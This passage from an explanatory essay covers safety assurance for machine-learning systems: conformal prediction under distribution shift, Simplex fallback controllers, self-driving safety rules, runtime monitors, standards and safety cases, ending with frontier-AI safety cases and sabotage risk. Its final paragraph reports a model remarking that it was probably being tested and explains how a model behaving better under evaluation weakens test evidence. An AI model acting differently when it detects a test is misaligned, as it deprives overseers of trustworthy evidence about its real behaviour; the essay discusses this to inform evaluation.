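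The larger problem is that the guarantee, like a PAC guarantee, holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 images are taken in daytime and 50 at night. If the margin contains the true distance in 94% of the daytime images but only 14% of the night ones, it succeeds in 893 + 7 = 900 cases, which meets the guaranteed 90%. An engineer can calibrate separately for day and night, but this requires identifying the groups in advance and having enough images of each. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference* (2019) that, without further assumptions, a guarantee for every individual input requires margins too wide to be useful.

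Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If the engineer calibrated the network in clear weather and fog doubles its errors, the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. In drone racing, a drone trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed such drones after a small change to the track, according to the National Academies. A margin calibrated on the old track would not have predicted this drop in performance.

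Statisticians have found partial remedies. If an engineer knows how much more common each kind of image has become, giving the calibration scores different weights restores the guarantee, but this requires some knowledge of the new distribution. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It changes the permitted error rate after every prediction:

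α(next) = α(now) + γ · (α(target) − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Each miss widens the following ranges, and each success narrows them slightly. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. However, the system has to learn the true answer after each prediction, and the guarantee allows many misses close together. That could be acceptable when forecasting electricity demand, but a car that misjudges every distance in the first minute of fog may crash before later predictions bring the share of misses back to the target.

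### A simple program in charge of a complicated one

Engineers can also design a system so that its safety does not depend on the learned component being right. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes one such design, called Simplex. A complicated controller normally runs the system, and a simple one serves only to keep it safe. A small program checks the system's state several times a second and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

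In the emergency-braking example, a learned planner could drive the car while a simple program holds the brakes in reserve. The planner may keep control for another T seconds if the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

d ≥ 2 + vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

Here v is the speed, a is the car's strongest acceleration and b is its braking rate. The formula allows for the worst thing that the planner could do, which is to accelerate towards the obstacle until the next check. At 20 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s², the limit is 29.8 metres. (For simplicity, the obstacle is stationary and the brakes respond at once.)

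The proof has two cases. If the condition holds, the car will still have room at the next check to stop 2 metres from the obstacle, whatever the planner does. If it doesn't hold, the simple program brakes immediately, and this works because the previous check left enough room. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it applies even if the planner is a network with a trillion parameters or steers and brakes at random.

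Some F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind to prevent the pilot from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if only an immediate climb will avoid a crash, it takes control and climbs. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The designers didn't have to model the pilot, but they did have a good model of everything else, because the terrain doesn't move.

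In traffic, the surroundings also move, so the simple program needs limits on what other people may do. Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed such limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). If every vehicle followed their rules, none would collide, and a car that follows them never causes a crash, although another driver may still hit it. The gap a car must keep depends on the assumed reaction time, acceleration and braking. At 20 m/s, with a half-second reaction time and equal braking, 10 metres is enough. If the following car might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that half-second and then brake at only 4 m/s², while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the gap has to be 43 metres, and in a dense city other drivers would keep moving into it.

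### The proof still needs to know what is there

The condition on d is only useful if the car can measure d. If d comes from a camera and a neural network, the proof assumes that the network detects every obstacle, which nobody can prove. The design still makes the problem much smaller, because an engineer no longer has to trust the planner and the network only has to detect obstacles, not classify them.

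Radar and lidar (which uses laser pulses) make that task easier because they measure distance directly. They can still fail, for example when spray causes reflections or a black car returns little light. Using several sensors helps, but the argument about voting programs applies to them too. Heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar, so their failures are not independent. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000, both can be expected to miss the same obstacle more often than the once in 100 million that independence would imply.

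A fatal crash in 2018 shows why distance alone may not be enough. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her movement with each change, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The sensors had worked, but the software's assumptions about where each kind of object might go, which are part of E, were wrong.

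### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The guarantees above all fail under distribution shift, so engineers want a program that detects it. A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates, and can slow a self-driving car or call for help when something looks wrong. Some monitors are simple and reliable, but they cover only the conditions that someone anticipated. For example, a rain sensor can keep a car from driving itself in a storm, and comparing radar and camera data can reveal when the two disagree.

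A more general monitor would detect any input unlike the training data. One approach is to train a network to estimate how probable each image is, and to raise an alarm when the probability is low. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained such networks on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The networks assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on. Other methods do better, but the National Academies conclude that existing methods still struggle to determine whether training data cover a new input. Because of the curse of dimensionality, every photograph is far from every other, so "covered" has no obvious definition.

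False alarms also limit how useful monitors are. If a car makes 20 decisions a second and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary images, it would get a false alarm about every five seconds. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but this delays its response to real problems. The right response can also be unclear. Slowing down is usually safe on a city street, but several robotaxis have stopped in front of emergency vehicles, and an airplane cannot stop in the air.

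### How safety standards treat learned components

Most safety standards predate these methods. IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four levels, with the strictest tests and the most backup equipment required at level 4. Other standards adapt this approach for particular industries. ISO 26262 does so for cars, but only about half of its verification methods suit a component with no specification. In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to trace every piece of code to a written requirement and to run tests that exercise all of it. Neither rule is useful for a neural network. Nobody can trace one of its parameters to a requirement, and a single photograph may exercise nearly every line of its code, because the same few lines of arithmetic process every image.

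Another standard, ISO 21448, addresses accidents that happen when nothing has broken. For example, a working camera may still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers following the standard search for such situations and try to reduce the number that remain unknown, which suits learned components better than searching for broken parts. Newer guidance covers machine learning directly. A 2024 proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency adds requirements for the training data and for the conditions in which a network may operate, and ISO/PAS 8800, from the same year, does something similar for cars. Under these documents, developers are mostly expected to justify their data and tests, because nobody can write the missing specification.

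The 2025 report by the National Academies finds that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely talk to each other. It compares an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, which it considers excellent, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems may have to achieve, and concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts errors per photograph and the second counts failures in operation. A car photographs the same pedestrian many times, so missing one frame may not matter. The conclusion is still sound because, as Butler and Finelli argued, testing could not show that a network failed so rarely, even if it did. The report recommends designing the rest of the system on the assumption that perception will often be uncertain, as designs with a fallback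 controller do.

Many industries combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car avoids pedestrians in Phoenix, supported by narrower claims about the sensors, the network, the brakes and the staff who can help remotely. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as a proof for the brake controller or test results for the network. The argument is only as good as its weakest necessary claim, and people have to judge whether the list of hazards is complete. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version.

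### Frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable general AI models have begun to argue for safety in a similar way. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes several arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Another is that monitoring and other controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model could otherwise cause one. A third, the hardest of the three to support, is that the model will behave well even where it could do harm.

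Anthropic's 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 combined arguments of these kinds. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The evidence came from tests of the model's abilities and behaviour and from the safeguards around its use. The report contains no proof about the model. It also has no equivalent of Waymo's mileage, because such an outcome has never happened and nobody could wait to measure its frequency.

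Such tests can establish little about rare behaviour. By the rule of three, if a model completes 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure, its failure rate in similar conversations is probably below 3 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have 30,000 failures a day. Real conversations also differ from the tests. Some users deliberately search for wording that gets past the safeguards, so their attempts are not random samples from any fixed distribution.

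The model may behave differently in a test than in real use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs during safety tests sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind will not strengthen that evidence. Road tests of a pedestrian detector don't have this problem, because the detector receives the same kind of image in a test as in ordinary driving.
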